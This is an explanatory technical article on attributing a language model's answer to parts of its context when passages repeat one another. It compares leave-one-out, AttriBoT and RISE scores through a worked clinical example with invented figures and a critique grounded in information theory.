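# Attributing a language model's answer to its context when inputs repeat one another

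## The question and why repeated information complicates it

Context attribution is the task of scoring how much each piece of a language model's input influenced a given answer. This input, called the context, can include instructions from whoever deployed the model, passages fetched by a search system, records, and earlier turns of the conversation. People who have to rely on the answer want to know which of these it came from. A clinician may want to check the note behind a recommendation, and a security team may want to find the sentence that an attacker planted.

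Like many methods, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that removing a part of the context that led to the answer should change the answer substantially. This works well when each fact appears only once. But contexts often state a fact several times, and the model can then take it from a second place when the first is removed. Depending on the method, a passage that states such a fact may receive all, some or none of the credit for it. The methods disagree partly about measurement and partly about what "influence" ought to mean.

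### Log-probability and context units

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a context C, a question Q and an answer R made of the tokens r₁ to rₙ:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02 (in natural logarithms). A log-probability is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean a more probable answer. An increase of 1 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and an increase of 6 multiplies it by about 400.

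To attribute an answer, the analyst alters the context and computes the log-probability the model now assigns to that same answer, without generating a new one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues alter the context by deleting the tokens of the chosen pieces, and note that a placeholder could replace them instead. To attribute a single sentence of the answer, the analyst counts only that sentence's tokens and also conditions on the part of the answer that precedes it.

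Log-probability, however, measures how likely a particular wording is, and the wording can change while the claim stays the same. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that says the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers. If a change to the model makes it answer "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same, but "At least 3,000 kilometers" would be a different claim. They therefore propose comparing what the answers assert as well as how probable they are. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, similarly judge a piece of context by whether it helps the model reach the correct answer. When inputs repeat one another, the two measures can disagree. Deleting a passage that the answer quotes word for word may make the quotation less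 probable, even though a paraphrase elsewhere preserves the answer's substance.

A context unit is a piece of the input that receives a score. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a unit can be a block of system instructions, a worked example, a retrieved passage, a dialogue turn, a software tool's output, an entry in an agent's memory or the user's question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not count the question as a unit, and they mostly score sentences. Retrieved documents already have boundaries, but in a free-form prompt, as Worledge and colleagues observe, someone has to decide where one unit ends and the next begins.

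What counts as repetition depends on the size of the units. If a passage gives a dose in its first sentence and again in its last, an auditor who splits the context into sentences will find two units with the same content, but one who splits it into passages will find only one unit.

An attribution method takes a list of d context units and returns d numbers, each of which should reflect how important its unit was to the answer, but this definition leaves "important" undefined.

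### Influence, support and training data

Researchers also use "attribution" for tracing an answer to documents in the training data. Testing that exactly requires retraining the model without the document in question. Context attribution keeps the trained model as it is and changes only its input, which takes one more pass through the model. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes the two by where the data come from. They overlap when the context states something that the model also learned in training. Removing the passage may then have little effect on the answer, even if no other passage repeats it.

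Another distinction, defined by Worledge and colleagues, applies to both tasks. A source corroborates an answer if it supports what the answer claims, and contributes to the answer if it helped cause it. A corroborative test compares only texts. It checks whether the source contains the exact words or a valid paraphrase, or whether the claim follows logically from the source. The same sources would therefore corroborate the same answer if a different model had produced it. A contributive test examines what a particular model would have done without the source. Worledge and colleagues first defined this test for training data, then suggested a version for context in an appendix. That version, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues took up, examines what the answer would be if the source were missing from the input.

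Corroborative and contributive attribution can give different results. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim that nothing in the context supports, a corroborative method finds no source, while a contributive method can identify the misread sentence. A passage may also fully support an answer without having helped produce it, which is common when inputs repeat one another. Two copies of a fact corroborate an answer equally well, whether the model used one, the other or both. Worledge and colleagues allow for ranking sources that pass the same test, for instance by putting a primary source above a derivative one, but such a ranking reflects what a reader finds useful and is not evidence of what the model did.

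### Kinds of repetition

The strictest kind of repetition is the exact copy. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, defines it as two chunks of text that have the same length and agree in every byte, so identifying one requires no threshold or judgement. A paraphrase states the same fact in other words and may be in a different medium. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined long PDF documents in which a sentence often restates a value from a chart. They call this a strict copy when both places give the same value for the same thing ("92%" and "fully 92%"), and a loose copy when the second supports the same conclusion with less precision or a different scope ("33%" and "about a third"). Loose copies complicate attribution because they can support part of an answer. If the exact figure is removed, a model might still say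 that a minority agreed, but not how large it was.

Here, a copy is a context unit that by itself states the same fact as another unit, word for word or in other words. The definition refers to facts because passages often overlap only in part. One hospital letter may give a patient's allergies and current drugs, and another the allergies and a surgical history. These letters are copies only with respect to the allergies. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, break passages into atomic facts, the smallest statements that stand on their own, and look for repetition fact by fact. In their data, overall similarity between passages was a poor guide to how often facts recurred. Passages of the United States Code were more similar to one another than passages of company annual reports were (40.7% against 35.1% on average), but only 25.1% of the legal facts recurred in another passage, compared with 63.2%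 of the financial ones.

Some passages support a fact only together. If a reader learns from one passage that the treasurer signed the contract, and from another who the treasurer was, neither passage alone is enough to identify who signed. Yuan and colleagues call such passages a combination and distinguish them from copies. Removing either passage in a combination breaks the inference, but a fact that appears in two copies is still there after one is removed. Real contexts contain both combinations and copies. *MaxShapley* (2025), a proposal for crediting the sources of search answers, starts from the observation that such sources both complement and overlap one another.

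### Where repetition comes from

Much of this repetition comes from retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits documents into chunks, stores them in an index and places the chunks that best match a question in the model's context. If five chunks state the fact that the question is about, all five tend to rank high. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes more generally that documents collected for a single query are prone to overlap. The amount of repetition depends on the field. In Cho and Lee's data, 49.7% of the facts in patents recurred in another passage, compared with 1.4% of those in general Wikipedia articles, so experience with Wikipedia questions may be a poor guide to professional use.

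The retrieval software also adds repetition. Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026), in *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering*, point to duplicate documents, consecutive chunks that overlap on purpose to keep each sentence with its surrounding text, and boilerplate, such as headers and legal notices, that templates repeat across documents. Overlapping chunks repeat text without being identical, so a filter for exact copies does not remove them. Schelpe adds systems that pool the results of several search methods, mirrored web pages, and indexes that hold the same passage under two identifiers. He writes that 15 retrieved chunks are often five passages, each repeated about three times.

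Schelpe's own measurements are more mixed than that. He works at the company Corbenic AI and ran the tests with a deduplication engine that he describes in a companion paper, so he has some interest in finding duplicates. Removing exact copies saved 0.16% of the text in a collection of 22.2 million passages for academic search research. It saved 24.03% in a collection of 1,526 passages that he assembled from article revisions, successive versions of papers and question-and-answer pages to imitate company archives. A third figure, 80.34% for 5,000 chat conversations, counts text that a program sends again with every new turn of a conversation. Each turn appears only once within any one call to the model, so this figure measures repetition across calls rather than copies in a single context.

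People also copy information. Authors repeat a chart's main value in the summary, accountants print one figure in several statements, and clinicians paste earlier notes into new ones. Yuan and colleagues found such copies for about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark of long documents, so they are too common to ignore.

Repetition also occurs in agents, which are language models that act over many steps and keep notes for later use. Sengupta and colleagues observe that an agent's memory may duplicate its state for reliability, and that prompts restate instructions. They add that this can mislead an auditor because repeated statements look like many sources in agreement. If a mistaken instruction enters the memory once and the agent carries it into four later entries, the context holds five entries that all come from one source.

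### Three questions that are easily confused

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse when using a removal test. The necessity of a unit is whether the answer changes when only that unit is removed. Dependence on a fact is whether the answer changes when every copy of the fact is removed. The source read is the copy from which the model took the fact.

One of their examples shows the difference. A question about a survey report asks for the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark lists only the first chart as the evidence. If that chart is covered, a model can still find 92% in the other three places, so the finding that the chart was unnecessary is correct. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the answer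 does not depend on what the chart shows, or even that the model answered without using the document. Testing those conclusions requires covering all four places at once.

Neither test identifies which source the model read. If two units state the same fact, the model may have used one of them in the original run and used the other only once the first was missing. Removal shows how the model behaves with an altered context, but the question is which source it used in the unaltered one. Removing the second unit, or both, does not help, because a model that had relied on the second from the start could behave in exactly the same way.

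Trinh and colleagues draw a useful distinction between necessary and sufficient units. A unit is necessary if removing it from the full context makes the model's answer wrong, and sufficient if the model can recover the answer from that unit alone. Two copies of the same information can each be sufficient without either being necessary, whereas if the answer requires combining two units, both can be necessary even though neither is sufficient. A single score per unit can't easily express both properties, and much of the dispute over attribution scores is about which one the score should measure.

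Which question matters depends on the decision. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know whether a passage is necessary for the answer. If a fact in the records turns out to be false, the urgent question is whether the answer depended on it, wherever it appeared. When the copies come from different sources, such as a hospital laboratory and an anonymous upload, it matters which copy the model read.

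### A running example

Suppose a doctor asks a language model to suggest an antibiotic, and the context contains three units. Note A records that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and note B is a copy of note A. Passage C records that the patient has weak kidneys. The model recommends a drug that is not a penicillin, at a reduced dose.

The table gives the increase in the answer's log-probability relative to an empty context, which contains the doctor's question but none of the three units. All figures are invented.

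| Units in the context | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A alone, B alone, or A and B | 6 |
| C alone | 4 |
| C with A, C with B, or all three | 10 |

If the answer's log-probability were −11 with an empty context, it would be −1 with all three units, and its probability would rise from about 1 in 60,000 to about 37%. Either note about the allergy adds 6 to the log-probability, and a second note adds nothing more. The information about the kidneys separately adds 4, for a total gain of 10. This example is simplified, since a repeated warning might raise a real model's confidence a little, and information in the middle of a long context can have less effect than information near either end, as Berdyugina and colleagues mention.

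Comparing rows of the table establishes the necessity of each unit and the answer's dependence on each fact. It does not establish which source the model read, because a model that always takes the allergy from A when it can and one that always prefers B could both produce these numbers. The table also does not show that A is the original. If A's writer made a mistake, B repeats it, and a doctor who took the two notes for independent confirmation would be wrongly reassured.

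Researchers have taken four views of how to handle units that repeat one another. In the unique-contribution view, a unit gets credit only for what no other unit supplies. Leave-one-out scores and RISE (Sengupta and colleagues) apply this view in different ways. In the credit-sharing view, units that carry the same information split the credit for it, most often using Shapley values. In the fact-level view, all copies of a fact count as one unit, and the score belongs to the fact. In the source-tracing view, the goal is to find the copy that the model actually read, using the model's citations and internal computation as evidence.

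## Crediting only what no other input supplies, as leave-one-out and RISE do

The unique-contribution view credits a context unit only for what no other unit supplies. The first argument for it is that giving every copy of a passage a high score makes pasted text look like independent confirmation to people reading the scores.

Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a prompt that repeats a safety instruction five times word for word. The model typically behaves the same as if the instruction appeared once, but a method that judges each unit separately may assign it about five times as much importance. Repetition also inflates the total in the running example if each unit is scored by the gain from adding it to an empty context. Notes A and B then get 6 each for the same allergy, and passage C gets 4 for the kidneys. These scores add up to 16, but the whole context raises the log-probability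 by only 10.

An attacker could exploit a score that rises with repetition, since anyone who can plant a false sentence in a document can usually plant it ten times. Sengupta and colleagues point out that such a score would make the sentence seem more legitimate than it is.

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate this view with a traveller who asks three people the way to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left, person B repeats this advice, and person C says to take the second right. The traveller turns left. Crediting all three equally would be wrong, because C advised the opposite. They think most of the credit should go to A. B gets almost none because B adds nothing to what A said, and C gets almost none because C's advice does not help to explain a left turn once A's advice is known. But A also adds nothing to what B said, so A gets more credit than B only because A spoke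 first.

### The leave-one-out score

The most direct way to apply this view is to remove a unit and see what happens. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score by a short procedure:

1. Give the model the question and the full context, let it generate an answer R, and record the log-probability of R.
2. Remove one unit and compute the log-probability that the model now assigns to the same R.
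3. Subtract the new log-probability from the original one to get the unit's score.
4. Put the unit back and repeat the procedure for the next unit.

In symbols, with Cᵢ for the i-th unit and C₋ᵢ for all the other units:

LOO(Cᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C₋ᵢ, Q)

A large positive score means that the answer becomes much less probable without the unit, and a negative score means that it becomes more probable. A score near zero can mean that the unit was irrelevant or that another unit made up for its removal.

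Suppose the context in the running example contains only note A and passage C. With both present, the answer's log-probability is −1. Removing A lowers it to −7, so A scores 6 and the answer becomes about 400 times less probable. Removing C lowers it to −5, so C scores 4. The scores add up to 10, which is the whole gain over an empty context, and dividing by 10 gives shares of 0.6 for the allergy and 0.4 for the kidneys. This result is uncontroversial because the two units contain different information and the effect of each does not depend on the other.

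*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that puts 26 explanation methods into one framework, traces the reasoning behind the score to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. This method identifies a cause by comparing a case where it is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. The survey's warning about correlated features applies directly to repeated inputs. Removing such features one at a time can produce scores near zero for the whole group, even when the group matters a great deal.

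Whether a score should credit only what no other input supplies depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt benefits from learning that a unit is expendable. In slides for a conference talk, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) also suggest using attribution scores to reward people who provide useful content. Under leave-one-out, two publishers who supplied the same essential fact might both earn nothing.

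### Making leave-one-out cheap

Leave-one-out runs the model once on the full context and once with each unit removed. Doubling the number of equally long units doubles the number of removals and makes each run about twice as long, so the total computation roughly quadruples. Liu and colleagues developed AttriBoT, a set of shortcuts that can be combined, to reduce this computation.

One shortcut reuses earlier computation. As a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the analyst removes the twentieth sentence, the stored results for the first nineteen are still valid. Reusing them saves about half the work, averaged over all positions. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times rather than the theoretical 2, and the scores changed only by small rounding errors.

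Hierarchical search saves more by first removing whole paragraphs. In a document of ten paragraphs, the analyst might keep the two with the highest scores, join them into a shorter context and remove their sentences one at a time. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia paragraphs, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

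A smaller model can also stand in for the large one. The large model writes the answer, and the small model computes how probable that answer is with and without each unit. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. A stand-in from a different model family did somewhat worse. To recover some of the lost accuracy, the analyst can use the small model to discard unpromising units and then score the rest with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring units included 85% of the units with exceptionally high scores under the large model.

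Combining the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out in some settings, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. The faster method loses some accuracy, which Liu and colleagues measured by how near the top of the ranking a method placed the most important units. When they compared the rankings with evidence that people had marked in HotpotQA, a 300-fold speed-up reduced this measure by about 10%. For Llama, AttriBoT reproduced leave-one-out scores better than the other methods they tried that used a similar amount of computation. Simple attention weights were an exception with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, where they did unexpectedly well.

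Repetition could make the shortcuts that discard units less accurate, because discarding units changes the context in which the remaining ones are scored. Suppose two paragraphs state the same dose. Removing either one hardly affects the answer, so both rank low and the search may discard both. If it keeps one, the dose appears only once in the shortened context, and its sentence may get a high score that exact leave-one-out would never give it. The correlation of 0.97 does little to rule this out, because it comes from Wikipedia text, where Cho and Lee found few repeated facts. Hospital records or company reports would be a harder test.

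Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that shortcuts of this kind have no formal guarantee of accuracy, and they prove one for a different method. They give each unit a weight from 0 (fully visible to the model) to 1 (fully hidden), and weights in between partly hide the unit from the model's attention. The answer's log-probability is then a smooth function of the weights, which they approximate with a Taylor series around the full prompt. A standard calculation gives the first-order terms for every unit at once. The method estimates the higher-order terms from random combinations of weights, then removes outright the few units whose estimates look least certain.

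The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. If it holds, the number of model evaluations needed to keep every error to about ε is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the prompt is. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary pass through the model. Liaw and colleagues tried the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 12 passages, one containing the answer and 11 irrelevant. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that removing all 12 passages in turn might have been faster. Since no passage repeated another, the experiment does not show how accurate the estimates are when copies are present. Even a perfect estimate would share the leave-one-out score's tendency to give repeated information almost no credit.

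### The case against existing scores

Sengupta and colleagues think that none of the usual methods handles repetition properly. Attention scores add up the weights that a model places on earlier tokens when it computes each new one. These weights miss some of the ways that context affects the output. When a context repeats itself, the weights also tend to spread across the copies. The scores may change little between versions of a prompt, but only because the credit is diffuse in all of them.

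Gradient scores measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the input. Sengupta and colleagues object that these scores can depend on how engineers parameterised the model and do not separate the contributions of related inputs. They consider studies of a model's internal mechanisms stable and able to account for redundancy, but think such studies need too much computation to monitor a system while it runs.

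Their main objection to perturbation scores, which include leave-one-out, is that the question can receive most of the credit. If an analyst counts the question as a unit and removes it, the answer becomes improbable no matter what evidence the context contains. In one of their examples, the question received 92% of the credit. This is a problem for anyone trying to find out which evidence mattered, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues have a simpler remedy. They keep the question in place and score only the other units.

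Sengupta and colleagues also claim that copies inflate perturbation scores by providing more units to remove. This is doubtful for leave-one-out, because if a fact appears twice, removing one copy leaves the other in place, and the fact usually gets too little credit. The claim is much more plausible for methods that score each unit in isolation. Leave-one-out already applies the principle that Sengupta and colleagues defend, and their proposal differs from it mainly in what it averages over.

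### How RISE defines unique contribution

That proposal, published in February 2026, is RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation). Two unrelated methods share the name, and neither scores a context unit by what it adds beyond the other units. *RISE* (Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018) explains image classifiers by hiding random parts of an image and averaging the model's predictions over the versions in which a given region is visible. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for a method that traces a language model's output to its training data.

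Sengupta and colleagues' RISE scores whole context units, not single tokens. The analyst also chooses a target T, the part of the model's behaviour to explain. By default, T is the next-token distribution, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. T can also be a single token sampled from that distribution, or a generated span of several tokens. The span is the natural choice for auditing a recommendation, because few recommendations depend on a single token.

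The raw contribution of unit Cᵢ is its conditional mutual information with the target:

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ)

I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable when another becomes known. The vertical bar means "given", so the formula measures how much Cᵢ reveals about T to someone who already knows all the other units, and its value is never negative.

For example, suppose that half of a hospital's patients have no drug allergy, a quarter are allergic to penicillin and a quarter to sulfa drugs. Each record contains a vague note that states only whether the patient has a drug allergy, and a specific note that names the drug, if any. The target T is whether the model avoids penicillin, which it does exactly when the patient is allergic to penicillin.

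Someone who has read only the vague note can predict T for patients without an allergy, but has to guess at even odds for the rest. Reading the specific note as well removes that uncertainty, which is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, for each patient with an allergy. It removes none for the others, so the specific note contributes about 0.35 nats averaged over all patients. The vague note contributes zero, because anyone who has read the specific note already knows what is in the vague one. The unique-contribution view works best in cases like this, where one unit contains everything in the other and more.

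The RISE score turns these contributions into shares:

RISE(Cᵢ) = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_d + ε)

Here d is the number of units, and ε is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻¹², that prevents division by zero. In the hospital case, the specific note gets a share of 1 and the vague note gets 0. Apart from the effect of ε, the shares add up to 1, which makes the units of one context easy to compare. But dividing by the total hides its size. Contributions of 6 and 4 produce the same shares as contributions of 0.006 and 0.004, though the context hardly mattered in the second case. Sengupta and colleagues recommend reporting when the total is close to zero, and an auditor would benefit from asking for the total every time.

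### RISE as an average change in the output

The same quantity can be written as a comparison between two distributions. Sengupta and colleagues start from the definition of conditional mutual information, which is the average of this logarithm:

log [ p(T, Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ) / ( p(T | C₋ᵢ) × p(Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ) ) ]

By the ordinary rules of probability, the numerator equals p(T | Cᵢ, C₋ᵢ) × p(Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The factor p(Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ) then cancels, which leaves the logarithm of p(T | Cᵢ, C₋ᵢ) / p(T | C₋ᵢ). Averaging over the possible values of T first, and then over contexts, gives

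I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) = E[ D_KL( p(T | Cᵢ, C₋ᵢ) ‖ p(T | C₋ᵢ) ) ]

E denotes the average over contexts. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over every possible outcome t. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the hospital case, it is zero for each patient without an allergy and 0.69 for each patient with one, because for the latter the specific note turns even odds into certainty.

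This form is easiest to interpret when T is a sampled token or span. If T is the next-token distribution itself, as in the default, the mutual information depends only on whether different contexts produce different distributions, not on how far apart those distributions are. Taken literally, this form could then give a passage that moved a drug's probability between 0.80 and 0.81 as much credit as one that moved it between 0.80 and 0.10.

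The KL form also prevents RISE from giving negative scores, unlike leave-one-out, so a unit that opposed the answer can still get a high score. Suppose a model reads A's and B's advice about the café and gives "left" a probability of 0.95, and adding C's advice lowers this to 0.80. C's leave-one-out score for "left" is about −0.17, which correctly shows that C argued against it. The KL divergence for C is about +0.14, because C changed the distribution. C would get a score of zero, as the analogy requires, only if C's advice made no difference to the model.

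### The zero-credit lemma

The formal basis for ignoring repetition is a lemma. If a unit Cᵢ and the target T are conditionally independent given the other units, meaning that the other units predict T just as well without Cᵢ, then Δᵢ is zero. The unit's RISE score is then also zero, provided that at least one other unit has a positive contribution.

The proof follows from the KL form. Conditional independence means that p(T | Cᵢ, C₋ᵢ) and p(T | C₋ᵢ) are the same distribution, so the divergence between them is zero in every context, and so is the average. Conversely, since divergence is never negative, the average can be zero only if the divergence is zero in every context that can occur.

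The vague allergy note meets the lemma's condition, as do a passage about an unrelated topic and a relevant passage that the model ignores. An auditor would respond differently to each of these cases but cannot distinguish them from the score alone. Exact copies also meet the condition, with the awkward result that neither copy gets credit when both are present.

### From information to log-probability

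RISE averages the difference log p(T | Cᵢ, C₋ᵢ) − log p(T | C₋ᵢ), which has the same form as a leave-one-out score for a single answer. In the hospital case, the ideal drop in log probability for a patient with a penicillin allergy would be 0.69, while the average over all patients is 0.35. An auditor investigating one patient's prescription will usually care more about the 0.69.

The two can still differ for a single patient, because removing a unit from the prompt is not the same as not knowing its contents. In the formula, p(T | C₋ᵢ) averages over everything the missing unit might have contained. Someone who knows that an allergy note exists but has not read it should allow for a penicillin allergy. A model given a record without the note may respond as if the patient has no allergy. Removing the note can then cause a much larger drop than the information in it would justify.

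*Explaining by Removing* gives two conditions under which changes in log-probability measure information. The analyst must replace a removed input with values drawn from its distribution given the remaining inputs, and the model's probabilities must match the true ones. The log-probability of the correct outcome then equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the inputs reveal about that outcome. Averaging over a dataset gives ordinary mutual information. The survey acknowledges that models rarely meet the second condition in practice, and deleting a passage without replacing it does not meet the first.

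The running example uses drops in log-probability in place of information. When the context contains only A and C, the drops are 6 and 4, so the RISE-style shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as for leave-one-out. A true RISE calculation would need the distribution of such records and of the model's responses to them, which a table about one patient doesn't provide.

### The cost of RISE and its lighter version

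RISE estimates one conditional mutual information for each unit, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of units. Each estimate also takes more computation when the sample contains more prompts or when each unit is represented with more dimensions. Sengupta and colleagues mention several families of estimator, including ones based on nearest neighbours, but don't commit to one. They expect the total computation to stay manageable because a prompt contains far fewer units than tokens and because an analyst can group related units.

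For everyday auditing, they recommend RISE-Lite, a version they describe as a lightweight scoring module that works with any model and needs no retraining. It uses stored representations of the units and stored next-token distributions, so it does not have to run the language model again for each unit. It would therefore need less computation than plain leave-one-out. However, they give no separate formula for RISE-Lite and do not specify how it turns the stored data into scores, so an auditor cannot tell from the description how closely its scores follow the definition of RISE.

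Sengupta and colleagues also adapt the idea to shortening a context before the model reads it. The software always keeps the most recent units, then adds the older ones that provide the most information about the target beyond what the recent units supply. It compares each older unit only with the recent ones, so two old copies of an important fact can both rank high. Avoiding that would require checking each new choice against those already made.

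## What RISE's theorems and experiments establish

In the running example, the allergy had a share of 0.6 and the kidneys a share of 0.4 when the context contained only note A and passage C. If the context also contains note B, the copy of A, removing A or B alone no longer lowers the answer's log-probability, while removing C still lowers it by 4. The table again uses these drops in place of conditional mutual information.

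| Unit | Drop without B in the context | Share | Drop with B in the context | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A (allergy) | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Note B (copy of A) | not present | not present | 0 | 0 |
| Passage C (kidneys) | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |

The kidneys receive all of the attribution, although they raised the log-probability by only 4 and the allergy raised it by 6. An auditor seeing these shares would probably conclude that the model had ignored the allergy. Leave-one-out produces the same zeros, but its scores add up to 4, while the whole context raises the log-probability by 10. The gap of 6 signals that something is wrong, and dividing the scores by their total hides it.

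### Why a copy changes the other scores

The zeros follow from Sengupta and colleagues' Corollary 1, which applies their zero-credit lemma to duplicates. They write elsewhere that RISE gives importance to at most one of two equivalent passages. This is true but imprecise, because RISE gives importance to neither passage.

In Proposition 1, however, they claim that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the other units unchanged. Note B is redundant once A and C are present, yet adding it moves A from 0.6 to 0 and C from 0.4 to 1. The chain rule for mutual information shows what went wrong. Under this rule, the information in two units equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds, and the order does not matter. For a unit Cᵢ, the original other units C₋ᵢ and the new unit B, this gives

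I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) + I(B; T | C₋ᵢ, Cᵢ) = I(B; T | C₋ᵢ) + I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ, B)

If B is redundant, the second term on the left is zero. Rearranging the rest gives

I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ, B) = I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) − I(B; T | C₋ᵢ)

Each unit loses the amount that B could reveal about the output if that unit were absent. Note A loses all 6 because B can fully replace it. Passage C loses nothing because B does not mention the kidneys. Its share rises only because the total has fallen. Proposition 1 therefore holds when the new unit cannot replace any of the others, as with a passage on an unrelated topic. It fails for copies, the main reason for wanting such a guarantee. An appendix proof about scoring units in groups makes the same mistake by treating A as equally informative whether or not the reader already knows B.

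Sengupta and colleagues also state their aim in two ways that are not equivalent. One is that repeating content must not increase its importance, which RISE satisfies. The other is that a statement should have the same importance however many times the context repeats it. RISE violates this, since the allergy's combined share falls from 0.6 to 0 when a second note mentions it.

The café analogy has the same problem. Sengupta and colleagues give most of the credit to person A, but their formula gives zero to both A and B, whose advice was the same. If C's contrary advice made even a small difference to the traveller's choice, C gets a share of 1 for the left turn, even though C advised against it. A formula that favoured the first speaker would compare each speaker only with earlier ones, using I(A; T), then I(B; T | A), then I(C; T | A, B). In the running example, this would give 6, 0 and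 4, which add up to the correct total of 10. But if the software had placed B before A in the prompt, B would get the 6.

### Passages that are informative only together

RISE also gives surprising results when two passages support a fact only in combination. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, provide the tools for analysing this. Their partial information decomposition splits what two sources X and Y reveal about a target T into four parts. Some information is unique to X and some is unique to Y. Redundant information is available from either source, and synergistic information is available only from both together. The parts satisfy these equations:

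I(X; T) = unique(X) + redundant

I(X, Y; T) = unique(X) + unique(Y) + redundant + synergistic

The conditional information I(X; T | Y) is what both sources reveal minus what Y reveals alone. Subtracting unique(Y) + redundant from the second equation leaves

I(X; T | Y) = unique(X) + synergistic

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) state this identity directly in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*. It means that RISE's raw contribution, which Sengupta and colleagues call "conditional unique dependence", includes information that is not unique to the unit.

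Suppose one passage states whether the treasurer or the secretary signed a contract, and another states which of those offices Ann holds and which Ben holds. All four combinations are equally likely. A reader with only one passage has even odds of naming the signer, but a reader with both can name the signer with certainty. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR). Each passage scores one bit because it gives a reader who already has the other passage one bit about the signer, the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. The scores therefore add up to two bits, although the signer's identity amounts to only one.

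The table compares this case with two others, all measured in bits. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) works through the first two rows with abstract variables.

| The two passages | Total information | Unique to each | Redundant | Synergistic | Raw RISE contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the same fact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Establish a fact only together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
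| State two separate facts | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

RISE gives the same contributions in the last two rows, so you can't tell from its scores whether the passages work together or separately. If the two contract passages are the only units, each gets half the credit and the double counting does no harm, but it matters once the context contains something else. Suppose a third passage gives the year of signing, with two years equally likely beforehand, and the answer has to name both the signer and the year. Each passage contributes one bit, so the signer gets two thirds of the credit and the year gets one third, even though both were equally uncertain. If a fourth passage repeats the year, all the credit goes to the signer.

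Scoring only the unique part would require a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about what that should be. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one. Several properties that researchers want from a definition are incompatible. Researchers have criticized Williams and Beer's own measure because it assigns one bit of redundancy to the two separate facts in the last row, even if they are independent. Under that measure, each passage has no unique information and the pair has one bit of synergy.

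The criticism of RISE does not depend on this dispute. Each passage in the last row contributes one bit under either definition, because unique and synergistic information add up to the same amount. This is true of every definition that satisfies the equations above, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) argues that a definition that abandons them may no longer decompose mutual information. The remedy also would not help with copies, because they have no unique information to score.

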